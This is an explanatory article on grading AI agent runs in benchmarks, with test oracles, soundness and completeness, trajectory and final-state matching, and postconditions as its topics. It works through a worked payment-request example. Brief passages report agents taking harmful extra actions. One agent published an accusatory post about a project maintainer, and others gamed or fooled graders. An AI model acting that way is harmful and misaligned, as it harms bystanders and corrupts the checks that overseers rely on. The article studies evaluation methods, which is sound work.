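# The Oracle Problem for Agent Tasks with Many Correct Solutions

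## Test oracles and tasks with many correct solutions

A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether the behaviour observed in a software test is acceptable. It may be a stored answer, a second program, a set of rules or a person. An AI agent here means a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a search function, a payment service or a command line. A benchmark for agents supplies tasks, a simulated environment and a grader, which returns PASS or FAIL for each run. The grader is a test oracle, though researchers also call it a verifier, an evaluator, a checker or, when its verdicts train a model, a reward function. Many agent tasks have far more correct solutions than anyone could list in advance, which makes a grader hard to build. An agent may also complete its task but do something along the way that its user would never have allowed.

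### Three payment requests

Suppose a user paid for a dinner with four coworkers, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, whose shares were $30 each. Only Dev has paid the user back. The user tells an agent: "Request the money for Friday's dinner from everyone who hasn't paid me back." The agent can use a payment app and the user's contacts, text messages and notes. By the end, it should have sent a $30 request to each of Ana, Ben and Chloe.

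In one straightforward run the agent opens a note that lists the diners, looks through the payment history, finds Dev's $30 there, and sends the three requests in alphabetical order with the description "Friday dinner". The ordered record of that run, with all its messages, tool calls and results, is its trajectory. The accounts and databases as the run leaves them are its final state. Opening the note was a read action, which changes nothing; sending a request was a write action. If the people who build the benchmark keep this run as a known correct one, it becomes the reference solution. Other runs might go like this:

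| Run | What the agent does | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Different order | Sends the requests to Chloe, then Ana, then Ben | Yes |
| Different lookup | Never opens the note; learns from a group chat who came and from text messages who paid | Yes |
| Different wording | Describes each request as "your share of Friday's pizza" | Yes |
| Missing request | Sends requests to Ana and Ben only | No |
| Duplicate request | Gets an error after the request to Ben and sends it again, although the first one had gone through | No |
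| Changed setting | Sends the three correct requests and makes all the user's future payments public | No |
| Message to an outsider | Sends the three correct requests and texts the coworkers' manager that they have not paid | No |

The runs with a different order, lookup or wording are valid variants, because they differ from the reference solution but still meet every requirement. The duplicate request, the changed setting and the message to the manager are harmful extras in runs that otherwise do everything the user asked. A grader that only checks for the three requests will pass all the runs with harmful extras, while one that requires an exact match with the reference trajectory will fail all the valid variants.

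### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978. It defines an oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviours from its incorrect ones, and the oracle problem as the challenge of making that distinction. Testers have long had tools that generate thousands of inputs, but when there is no procedure to judge the system's behaviour on each one, a person has to do it.

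In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker challenged the assumption that a tester knows the right output in advance. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. The typical case is a program that people write to find an answer they don't already have. The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* reports Weyuker's view that testers seldom have an oracle they could use in practice, and that often none exists.

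The dinner task is awkward for a different reason, which is that the tester has no single output to compare with. A colleague who read through a run would have little trouble judging it, and finding out who owes $30 doesn't take heavy computation. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in agents as "distributional rather than point-valued": one query may produce different, equally acceptable responses, so a check has to allow legitimate variation while still being precise enough to catch real failures.

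In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) applies software-testing terms to agent benchmarks. The benchmark's tasks are the test cases, a language model that plays the user generates the test inputs, the agent is the system under test, and the reward function is the oracle. Chen criticizes benchmark builders for treating the reward function as the definition of success and therefore not testing it.

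### Soundness and completeness

Barr and colleagues' formal definitions apply to agents without change. A stimulus is anything that can affect the system's observable behaviour, including explicit input, database contents and settings. A response is anything an observer can detect, such as a printed result, the state of a database or the time a computation took. A test is a sequence of stimuli and responses. For the dinner agent, the stimuli include the user's request, the starting accounts and the tools' replies, and the responses include the agent's calls, its messages and the final state.

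A test oracle *D* is then a partial function from sequences of test activities to true or false. The ground truth *G* is an imaginary oracle that covers every sequence and always gives the right answer. Two properties relate them, for any sequence *a*:

- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*): whatever the oracle accepts really is correct.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*): the oracle accepts whatever is correct.

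Barr and colleagues illustrate the notation with a program that squares its input, where the constraint *o* = *i*² covers infinitely many tests and allows only one correct output for each. The definition of an oracle does not require a unique correct output. The oracle *D* only has to recognise acceptable behaviour, not produce it. For the dinner task, *G* is true of a very large set of trajectories.

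Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a grader that fails every run is sound and one that passes every run is complete. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls the combination outcome validity, meaning that a positive result should be equivalent to success at the task. For graders that compare final states, its checklist requires the stored ground truth to include every state an agent could reach by succeeding, which supports completeness. It also requires the grader to check both relevant and irrelevant state, which supports soundness.

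Barr and colleagues note that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete. For agents, this is partly because of the evidence a grader uses. If the agent in the duplicate-request run notices its mistake and deletes the second request, and the app keeps no trace of it, the final state matches that of a clean run, although Ben's phone has buzzed twice. If that counts as a failure, a grader that uses only the final state cannot be both sound and complete, because the two runs need different verdicts but leave identical evidence. The grader must use more of the trajectory, misjudge one of the runs, or return no verdict.

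In Barr and colleagues' definition, "partial" means that *D* may return no verdict for some sequences. A dinner grader of this kind would return PASS or FAIL when the notes and the payment history agree on who owes what, and refer the other cases to a person. Weyuker's partial oracles instead check only part of what correctness requires. In an example from the essay on teaching, a tester who doesn't know what 1.465732 × 2.74312 equals can still reject 7,000,000.

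"Exactly three new requests are open" is a partial oracle in Weyuker's sense. Every correct run satisfies it, so a run that violates it is certainly wrong, but a run that bills three strangers also satisfies it. If *P* checks a necessary property, then *G*(*a*) ⇒ *P*(*a*), which is the definition of completeness. Such an oracle is therefore complete by construction, but it is unsound unless the properties it checks are together sufficient for correctness. Its completeness depends on the property being necessary, and test authors get that wrong quite often. By contrast, an oracle that is partial in Barr and colleagues' sense may be perfectly accurate whenever it returns a verdict.

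### Two kinds of error

Crossing the grader's verdict with the truth gives four cells.

| | The run is correct | The run is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader returns PASS** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP), or false acceptance |
| **Grader returns FAIL** | False negative (FN), or false rejection | True negative (TN) |

Four rates summarise the table:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of passed runs that are correct.
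- Recall, or true positive rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of correct runs that the grader passes.
- True negative rate = TN / (TN + FP), the share of incorrect runs that the grader fails.
- False positive rate = FP / (TN + FP), which is one minus the true negative rate.

A sound grader makes no false acceptances, so its precision is 1 as long as it passes anything, and a complete grader makes no false rejections, so its recall is 1. Inferring soundness or completeness from these scores is less safe. A precision of 1 on 200 hand-checked runs shows that the grader made no false acceptances among those runs, but the next agent may behave in ways that none of them contained. Precision also depends on how many of the agent's runs were correct, whereas the true negative rate is calculated only from incorrect runs.

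"Positive" here means PASS, as in Zhu and colleagues. Papers on bug finding usually use it to mean a failure, because they aim to detect faults. In *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement* (2019), Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues define a false positive as an assertion (a condition that the program checks as it runs) failing on a correct program state, and a false negative as an assertion holding on a wrong one. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) likewise counts a test as a true positive when it fails and should fail. Because the two conventions swap the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative", "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are safer terms. "Soundness" and "completeness" keep the same meanings, at least in Jahangirova and colleagues and Barr and colleagues. An assertion is sound when the states it accepts are a subset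 of the correct ones, and complete when the correct states are a subset of those it accepts.

People are bad at spotting these errors by reading an oracle. Jahangirova and colleagues showed 39 participants assertions and asked whether each one could reject correct states, accept wrong ones, or do neither. Participants were right 29% of the time, about what they would get by guessing among the three options.

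Whether an oracle more often accepts wrong behaviour or rejects correct behaviour seems to depend on the kind of oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies in which language models wrote or served as oracles for software, counts 38 studies that report weak or missing assertions and only 11 that report oracles so strict that they reject correct behaviour. The review cautions that these counts may not reflect how often each failure happens. The scripts that grade OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, tend to make the opposite error. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), human auditors checked every run that the scripts had passed and found no false acceptances. Among one agent's failed runs, two annotators marked 37 and 35 as false rejections, with 34 in common. This is only one benchmark, but the pattern is what one would expect from scripts written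 around one known solution, since incorrect runs seldom match that solution and many correct runs don't match it either.

### Where correct runs differ

The largest source of legitimate variety is the request, because users leave open details that they do not care about or never thought of. The dinner request does not specify a description, so "Friday dinner" and "your share of Friday's pizza" are equally good. *Agentic Reward Modeling* attributes some false rejections in OSWorld-Verified to ambiguous task descriptions and, for open-ended tasks, to scripts that list only some of the valid output formats.

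A task can also have many correct solutions because some of its actions can be done in any order. Two actions commute if the final state is the same whichever goes first. The three payment requests commute, which gives 3! = 6 correct orders, and a task with ten independent writes has 10! = 3,628,800. Looking up who paid and sending the requests do not commute, since the second step needs the result of the first. The grader in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated phone environment, ignores the order of independent goals but enforces the order of actions that depend on one another.

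Correct solutions can also write the same fact in different ways. An amount may appear as "30", "30.00" or "$30", and a date may appear in several formats. Some fields allow no variation, because a wrong account number would send a request to the wrong person. *Gaia2*'s grader therefore requires an exact match for identifiers and uses a language model to judge free text against a rubric.

Agents also reach the same result with different tools. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, compared successful runs with the reference solutions by dividing the number of commands the two shared by the number that appeared in either. The median was 21.4%, and some accepted runs shared none of the commands that mattered for the task with the reference. Agents can also establish the same facts in different ways. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) checked whether agents had established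 the necessary facts before acting, and tested its grader on valid runs that established those facts by unusual routes. Although the paper was deliberately looking for alternative routes, its grader at first rejected four of these runs. Two had retrieved the information along another path, one had obtained an equivalent fact from a different tool, and one had pieced the fact together from several observations.

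Finally, an agent may read information that turns out to be irrelevant, such as ten text messages that have nothing to do with the dinner it is working on. *Gaia2* allows unlimited reads without penalty because only writes change the environment. That is reasonable for most tasks, though a user might well object if an agent opened medical records while looking for a restaurant bill.

These sources multiply. Even the very small dinner task has too many correct solutions to list, because it allows six orders, a few lookup routes and any sensible description. But a plausible departure from the reference may still be a mistake. In 66.4% of the failed runs in *TerminalWorld*, the agent followed a reasonable procedure and got a functionally important detail wrong. Instead of building a target called `build-v5`, one agent told the build tool to read its instructions from a file called `Makefile-v5`.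 The command looked like a variant of the correct one, but it left the wrong final state.

### Harmless, disputable and harmful extras

The essay on teaching software testing reports the tester Doug Hoffman's 1998 argument that a check of the expected output will always leave something unexamined, because nobody can list everything that should hold after a test. A program that adds 2 and 2 may return 4 and yet have leaked memory, deleted a file or sent an unauthorised email. This is mostly a theoretical worry for a calculator, but an agent with access to someone's email and bank account has more ways to cause harm that the check would miss.

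Most extra actions are harmless, including most extra reads and repeated writes that change nothing. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) studied repeated writes using tasks from AppWorld, a simulated world of nine everyday apps. They made one of the agent's writes return a server error that did not show whether the write had taken effect, which is the situation behind the duplicate request to Ben. Across 16 models, they examined the runs in which the agent handled the error wrongly, nearly always by sending the write again without checking. In 51.2% of these runs the app rejected the repeat, in 3.7% the repeat went through but changed nothing, and in 41.3% the action took effect a second time. The app therefore determined whether much the same behaviour was harmless or harmful. Of the runs with a doubled effect, 20.6% still passed AppWorld's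 original grader.

Lia and Dipta also rank the actions that could go wrong by what is at stake. The mildest tier covers reversible actions that stay with the user, such as changing a setting or writing a note or draft. The middle tier covers actions that send something away or remove it, such as the text to the coworkers' manager. The top tier covers actions that move money or give out credentials. Ranking by type of action has a limit, because the changed privacy setting would fall in the mildest tier even though switching it back would not undo whatever other people saw in the meantime.

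Other extra actions are open to dispute. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a run in which a customer, played by a language model, held a basic-economy flight reservation that could not be changed. The agent proposed a separate new ticket for $54 instead, and the customer agreed. The paper classes the booking as an unrequested action because the task called for no new booking, but one could equally say that the customer requested it by accepting the offer. Lia and Dipta found similar cases when they compared their rule-based grader with two language-model judges on 200 runs. Each judge agreed with the rules on at least 95% of the verdicts. Both judges disagreed with the rules on eight verdicts, and in six of those they counted as harmful a write that the rules treated as reversible, such as adding a product to a shopping cart.

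Such cases raise doubts about *G* itself. *Harden and Catch* calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has one ground-truth oracle, since engineers and users may disagree about what behaviour is correct, but it assumes agreement so that it can state its definitions. Most work on graders has to make the same assumption. Where people disagree about an extra, a grader's precision is relative to the judgement of whoever labelled the runs.

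In the most extreme cases, there is little disagreement about whether an agent acted correctly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of how agents fail the people who use them, describes a coding agent whose task was to contribute code to a software project. When its contribution was rejected because an AI had written it, the agent searched for information about the volunteer who maintained the project and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

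### One run of an agent that varies

A conventional test suite runs one program on many inputs. If the program is deterministic, each input has one output, so a tester can check that output once, store it, and compare later runs against it. An agent can behave differently each time it receives the same request, so checking one run does not show whether the next is correct. The person writing the grader therefore has to write a rule for judging runs that have not happened yet.

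A PASS verdict also applies to only one attempt at a task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) calls the attempt a sample and the task an instance. To learn how reliably an agent handles an instance, an evaluator has to repeat the attempt and estimate a pass rate, and only then average over instances. Many evaluators skip the repetition. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six agent configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

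Repeating a task averages out the agent's randomness but doesn't correct the grader's mistakes. Suppose an agent always solves the dinner task correctly and sends the requests in alphabetical order in 60% of its attempts. A grader that requires alphabetical order will pass about 60% of them. Running a thousand attempts instead of ten will usually bring the measured pass rate closer to 60%, even though the correct rate is 100%.

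## Comparing a run with a reference solution

A grader that requires alphabetical order treats the order of the requests as a difference that matters. Grading runs against a reference solution involves many such choices, which together define an equivalence relation, a rule that sorts all possible runs into classes and treats the members of each class as the same. The grader passes a run *a* exactly when it is in the same class as the reference *r*, written *a* ~ *r*. The grader is sound if the class of *r* contains only correct runs, and complete if that class contains every correct run. Loosening the relation merges classes, so it can only add to the runs that pass. Some of the added runs will be valid variants, but others may be wrong.

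### Matching tool calls

The strictest relation in common use requires the same tool calls, with the same arguments, in the same order. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for a Google toolkit for building agents, calls this EXACT and lists it as the default. The "strict" mode in LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* is nearly the same, but lets the wording of messages differ. Researchers still use exact matching. *GRAFT* (2026), which presents a method for planning sequences of tool calls, reports it alongside a looser score that ignores order.

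Exact matching rejects all the valid variants in the dinner task, so it makes sense mainly when the path is part of the requirement. LangChain's example is an agent that must look up a policy before it authorises an action.

LangChain's "unordered" mode requires the same calls as the reference, in any order, so the run that bills Chloe first now passes. A run that sends the three requests on a guess and reads the payment history only afterwards now passes too.

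Several modes relax the matching of extra calls instead. ADK's IN_ORDER and ANY_ORDER, and LangChain's "superset", require every reference call to appear but allow others. A builder might choose one of these to let an agent do additional reading. However, these modes don't distinguish reads from writes, so they also allow the duplicate request, the changed setting and the text to the manager. LangChain's "subset" mode forbids calls that are not in the reference but allows reference calls to be missing, so it passes the run that never bills Chloe. These modes are not equivalence relations, since a run can contain the reference without the reference containing the run.

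A better way to allow extra reading is to compare only the writes. The run with the different lookup then passes, while a run with an additional write still fails. However, the grader no longer checks whether the agent looked anything up, or whether it read something it shouldn't have.

The table applies these relations to the seven runs, assuming that each incorrect run otherwise follows the reference. The last row compares the final databases, including the user's text messages but not record numbers or times.

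| Comparison | Different order | Different lookup | Different wording | Missing request | Duplicate request | Changed setting | Message to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | PASS | PASS | PASS | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |
| Same calls, same order | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |
| Same calls, any order | PASS | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |
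| Any order, extra calls allowed | PASS | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | PASS | PASS | PASS |
| Same writes, any order | PASS | PASS | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |
| Same writes, any order, flexible text | PASS | PASS | PASS | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |
| Same final database, exact text | PASS | PASS | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL |

### Order where it matters

Suppose the user adds, "Then tell the group chat that the requests are out." The task now has four writes, which an agent could perform in 24 orders. Only six are correct, because the message has to come last. A grader that requires the reference order rejects the other five correct orders, and a grader that ignores order accepts the 18 incorrect ones.

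A dependency graph captures the right ordering constraints. Each write in the reference is a node, and an arrow runs from one write to another if the first must come before the second. Here an arrow runs from each request to the message, and no arrows connect the requests. The grader passes any order that respects the arrows. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that work with images as well as text, likewise defines two calls as order-independent if no dependency edge connects them. The graph is stricter than ignoring order altogether, so here the grader rejects some runs that would pass if order were ignored.

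Sometimes the environment's rules make one step depend on another. In a shop task from *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), a customer wanted both a new delivery address and different items on a pending order. One agent had the right address but edited the items first, which changed the order's status and blocked the address update. The item edit succeeded, so checking each call separately would not have caught the mistake. Whoever writes the reference has to know about such rules to avoid passing runs that do the steps in the wrong sequence or failing correct runs by requiring a sequence that isn't necessary.

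### The ARE verifier

*Gaia2*'s grader combines most of these ideas. *ARE* (2025), the paper on the Meta platform that runs the benchmark, describes the procedure. The reference is the smallest set of writes that solves the task, arranged in a dependency graph, and the grader ignores reads.

1. The verifier counts how many times each write tool appears in the run and in the reference, and returns FAIL if the counts differ. All four incorrect dinner runs fail here.
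2. It puts the reference actions in topological order, meaning that each action comes after everything it depends on.
3. For each reference action in turn, it looks for an action in the run that uses the same tool and that it has not already paired with something else.
4. It runs a hard check on arguments that must be exact. A reply to an email must have the same email identifier as in the reference.
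5. It runs a soft check on flexible arguments such as the text of a message. A language model receives the user's task, both versions of the arguments and guidelines for that tool, and decides whether the two actions are equivalent. "Friday dinner" and "your share of Friday's pizza" should pass.
6. It checks causality: the run must already have performed the actions that correspond to everything the reference action depends on.
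7. If the reference specifies a delay, it checks timing relative to the preceding action. In *Gaia2* the agent may act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late.

The run passes if the verifier matches every reference action to one of the agent's actions. Because the counts were already equal, a full match leaves no extra writes, so the verifier doesn't need a list of forbidden ones. Meta's *Judge System for Scenario Validation*, the platform's documentation, describes one exception: by default the agent may send the user one more message than the reference does. The documentation also divides the soft check into separate tests, including ones for tone, signatures and leftover placeholders like "[Your Name]". Another, for the general sanity of messages, was added after an agent in training learned to fool an earlier version of the verifier.

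For tasks with several turns, the verifier runs at the end of each turn. The next turn normally starts only if the current one passed, because the next scripted event might not make sense if the agent has departed from the reference.

*ARE* tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled trajectories from agents built on various models and working on *Gaia2* tasks. It compared the verifier with a model judge that received all the actions and the same criteria in one prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B.

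| Grader | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| ARE verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Almost half the runs that the model judge passed were incorrect. The rounded figures imply that about a third of the 450 runs were correct and that the judge passed roughly a third of the incorrect ones. The ARE verifier made about nine errors, most of them false rejections. Meta had tuned the verifier's prompts for Llama, but with the same prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each gave a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.89. So the verifier's accuracy seems to come mostly from its structure, and the choice of model mainly affects how many correct runs it rejects.

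The result is strong, but the tasks suit the method. Annotators designed each *Gaia2* scenario to have a unique set of correct writes, and the verifier assumes that no write has an equivalent. If the reference sends a message with the Messages app and the agent uses the Chats app, the run fails. The labels recorded the verifier's expected verdict. If the labellers accepted the same assumption, rejecting a run that used the other app would count as correct, even if the run would have satisfied a user.

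The dinner task could easily violate the assumption. If the payment app also had a tool that sends the same request to several people at once, an agent could bill Ana, Ben and Chloe with a single call. The result would be the same, but the run would fail at the first step because the tool counts differ.

A smaller problem comes from greedy pairing, which matches actions one at a time. Suppose the reference has two messages to Ana, one that must mention $30 and one that must mention Friday. The agent sends "You owe me $30 for Friday" and "It was $30". If the grader pairs the first requirement with the first message, only "It was $30" remains for the Friday requirement, and the run fails even though the opposite pairing would have met both requirements. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, found greedy pairing in the code of three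 evaluation tools, including LangChain's package. Their library uses maximum bipartite matching, an algorithm that finds a pairing with as many matches as possible.

Greedy pairing does no harm when two calls match only if they are identical, because any two candidates for the same partner are then interchangeable. It can go wrong when a looser check lets one call satisfy several requirements. The ARE verifier also doesn't reuse an action after pairing it, so it could in principle make the same mistake, though the validation suggests this is rare on *Gaia2*.

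### Comparing final states

A grader can also ignore the actions and compare only what they left behind. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, popularised this approach for agents. Their benchmark puts an agent in customer service for a shop or an airline, with a language model as the customer. Each task comes with annotated write actions. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents against manipulative users, gives a compact definition of the target state that such annotations produce:

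*s** = Φ(*A**, *e*₀)

Here *e*₀ is the initial database, *A** is the list of annotated actions, and Φ replays them in order on a fresh copy. With replay, the annotator does not have to write out a whole database, and the environment fills in consequences such as a changed order status.

In one *τ-bench* task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she prefers the one that saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The reference solution contains one write, the return of the bottle. A run scores 1 if the final database is identical to the target and the agent's replies contain "54.04" and "41.64", and 0 otherwise. The agent may otherwise read any data and conduct the conversation in any way.

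For the dinner task, comparing final states now accepts the single call that bills three people, provided it creates the same records. It also accepts a run that first requests $20 from Ana and then amends the amount to $30. The method's main attraction is that it accepts any sequence of writes with the right result, including sequences nobody thought of.

However, comparing databases introduces a new problem, because it misses anything that leaves no trace in them. Yao and colleagues note that an agent might break the shop's policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still score 1. They therefore suggest that a pass may be necessary for success but not sufficient. Even necessity is hard to guarantee. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The experts found three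 false acceptances and eight false rejections in 112 runs on the shop tasks. The false rejections came from strict database comparisons and from checks on what the agent had told the customer.

A final state also cannot show that an agent did anything if the target state is the same as the starting state. According to *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating graders automatically, the reference solutions for 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench don't change the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the comparison. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe another τ²-bench task, in which the user asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool, and the grader marked the run as PASS.

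The same thing can happen when the correct solution does involve writes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) examined 206 tasks from STATE-Bench, which covers shopping, customer support and travel. Nine require writes that cancel each other out.

Another reason to compare writes, according to *ARE*, is that they record mistakes the agent later corrects. If an agent adds a calendar event with the wrong location and then fixes it, a comparison of final database states treats that run the same as one that got the location right the first time. *ARE* cites safety as a reason to distinguish the two runs, and adds that people find writes easier to read and annotate than differences between states.

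The grader's author still has to decide which corrected mistakes should fail a run. Nobody is worse off if an agent moves an event in its user's private calendar and then moves it back, but a payment request that it sends twice and then cancels has already bothered Ben. The record of writes lets a grader treat these two cases differently. The ARE verifier fails both because its counts allow no additional writes. *M^3-Bench* is more lenient because it pairs calls to the same tool regardless of step, so a wrong call followed by a correct one can still earn a match.

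### Fields that may vary

Two correct runs almost never produce byte-for-byte identical databases, so a grader usually normalises them before comparing them. It applies a function *n* that rewrites a state in a standard form, then checks whether *n*(*a*) equals *n*(*r*), where *a* is the run's state and *r* is the reference state. This always gives an equivalence relation because it tests ordinary equality between the normalised states.

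Identifiers that the system generates can differ between correct runs. If the payment app numbers requests as they arrive, request 501 is Ana's in the reference but Chloe's in the run that bills Chloe first. The grader can delete these numbers unless another record refers to them, such as a reminder attached to request 502. In that case, it has to replace each number consistently, for example with the recipient's name. The ARE verifier does something similar when a later event in the script replies to an email that the agent sent. The email's identifier can't be known in advance, so the reference contains a placeholder, and the verifier fills in the identifier from the agent action that it paired with the reference action. Identifiers that the agent has to choose correctly, such as the account that receives a request, must still match exactly.

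Removing all timestamps makes the dinner databases comparable, but it also removes the evidence that an agent told the group chat about the requests before sending them. The grader must also keep any due date on a request. Tolerance windows are a compromise, but they do not define an equivalence relation. With a tolerance of 25 seconds, 12:00:00 matches 12:00:20, and 12:00:20 matches 12:00:40, but 12:00:00 does not match 12:00:40. The verdict can therefore depend on when the reference run acted.

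Scripts are often enough to compare text with a fixed meaning. Meta's documentation lists checkers for phone numbers, dates, file paths and unordered lists. Free text needs a model or a looser rule, and a looser rule can accept a wrong answer. For example, a search for "41.64" would also match a reply that contains "141.64".

Insufficient normalisation is a common cause of false rejections. Vaghasiya and colleagues also audited 200 runs on version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which compares the state of a simulator with a reference. The experts disagreed with 40 of its verdicts. The researchers looked more closely at 50 multi-turn tasks, on which the grader had failed 25 runs, 20 of them for a state mismatch. In some of those 20 runs, the agent had left out a required action. In others, the states differed only in punctuation or in something irrelevant to the task,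 or the grader had compared a whole object when only a few fields mattered.

No equivalence relation can correct for a wrong reference. In one τ²-bench task, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708. It had also made all five expected calls, and its database matched the target, but it failed because the grader checked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations.

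### Tasks with several valid end states

Normalisation works when correct final states differ in ways that don't matter, but it helps less when they differ in substance. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to Boston on Friday, and two flights cost $120. Either booking is correct, but each puts a different flight in the database, so a grader with one reference fails one of the two valid choices. The grader can't ignore the flight number, because then it would accept a flight to Denver.

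Most benchmark builders avoid the problem by rewriting the task. Yao and colleagues made each instruction specific enough to permit only one outcome. If an instruction did not name a payment method, for instance, the simulated customer might choose a different one each time. The researchers ran every shop task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent and checked the tasks with few or no successes for remaining ambiguities. *I-PTC* (2026), which tests agents that call tools by writing code, takes a similar approach. Its queries include tie-breaking rules and output formats where necessary, and two authors reviewed every task for unstated assumptions, such as a hidden time-zone convention.

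Adding a tie-breaking rule to a request makes grading more reliable, but it changes what the benchmark measures. Real users rarely supply such a rule. An agent that does well on fully specified requests may still choose badly when a request leaves something open, and a benchmark built this way includes few tasks that test for this.

The alternative is to keep several references and pass a run that matches any of them. Arora and colleagues' library supports references with more than one route. Two acceptable flights require only two references, but the number grows quickly when a task involves several independent choices. A trip with four acceptable flights, five hotels and three restaurants has 60 valid end states. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which generates harder tasks for agent benchmarks, describes the target of final-state evaluation as a single state that a "gold" sequence of calls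 produces. For the trip, a builder would need either 60 such sequences or a grader that checks directly whether the flight, the hotel and the restaurant each meet the user's requirements.

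## Checking only the required results

The trip with 60 valid end states needs only three checks, one each for the flight, the hotel and the restaurant. Each check tests a *postcondition*, a property that must hold once the task is done. A grader built from postconditions inspects the final state and returns PASS if every property holds, without comparing the run with a reference solution.

### Postconditions for the dinner task

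Three assertions cover what the user asked for:

- *P*₁: there is a new, open request to Ana for $30.
- *P*₂: there is a new, open request to Ben for $30.
- *P*₃: there is a new, open request to Chloe for $30.

"New" means the request was absent from the starting state. Without that word, an agent that did nothing would satisfy *P*₁ if Ana already had an open $30 request for something else, such as a concert ticket.

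All the valid variants satisfy the three assertions, and so does a run that bills everyone with a single call. The run that leaves out Chloe violates *P*₃, but the runs with harmful extras still pass.

Postconditions also solve the problem of the two $120 flights to Boston. Both flights pass if the grader checks that the agent booked a Friday flight to Boston and that no such flight was cheaper. The grader can find the lowest price from the starting database. In the dinner task, someone has to work out that only Dev has paid, then write the other three names into the assertions. A mistake there would do as much damage as the wrong total of $1,628 did in the τ²-bench flight task.

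### Why necessary properties reject no correct run

The grader is the conjunction of its *k* properties:

*D*(*a*) = *P*₁(*a*) ∧ *P*₂(*a*) ∧ … ∧ *P*ₖ(*a*)

Suppose every property is necessary, so that *G*(*a*) ⇒ *P*ᵢ(*a*) for each *i*. A correct run then satisfies all of them and passes, so *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*). The grader is therefore complete, and every FAIL it returns is right. It accepts a wrong run exactly when that run satisfies every property on the list. Adding another necessary property can only turn some of these false acceptances into FAILs, so an author can keep strengthening the grader without rejecting a valid variant.

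A run fails if any assertion fails, so the errors from requiring unnecessary results add up. If ten assertions each reject a different 2% of correct runs, the grader rejects 20% of them.

Checking only the required results can let through runs that are very wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on reviving old software with coding agents, describes a fluid-dynamics task in which a 134-line program received full marks even though it had no grid on which to compute a flow. The program evaluated exact solutions available in the specification and always reported zero for a diagnostic it should have calculated. *Veritas* describes a grader for a genetics task that scored only the correct genes in an agent's answer, so adding wrong ones did not lower the score.

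### AppWorld's tests and OSWorld's getters

AppWorld has a task much like the dinner task, and Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, explains how its tests work. They are unit tests, small programs that each check one thing, and they examine how the databases have changed since the start of the run. Apart from the agent's answer, the tests for this task check three things:

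1. They check which database tables changed.
2. They check that the agent neither edited nor deleted any existing payment request.
3. They build a dictionary that maps the recipient of each new request to its amount, and compare this with the expected shares.

The dictionary contains the postconditions. It leaves out the order of the requests, their descriptions and whatever the agent read beforehand, so all valid variants pass. A request to a stranger would fail because it would add an entry, but a second request to Ben passes because it only overwrites the entry from the first. The first two checks go beyond the postconditions by restricting what else the agent may change.

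To see whether such tests catch missing or incorrect work, Abrich edited correct runs, for example by dropping a requested write or changing a value. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 edited runs. The tests in WorkArena, a benchmark of browser tasks in business software, rejected 84 of 93. The other nine were still correct because the field that the edited run skipped already contained the requested value. A grader that looked for the reference solution's actions would have failed those nine for a missing step. Abrich designed the edits after reading the graders' code, so the results don't show how often the tests would miss an agent's own mistakes.

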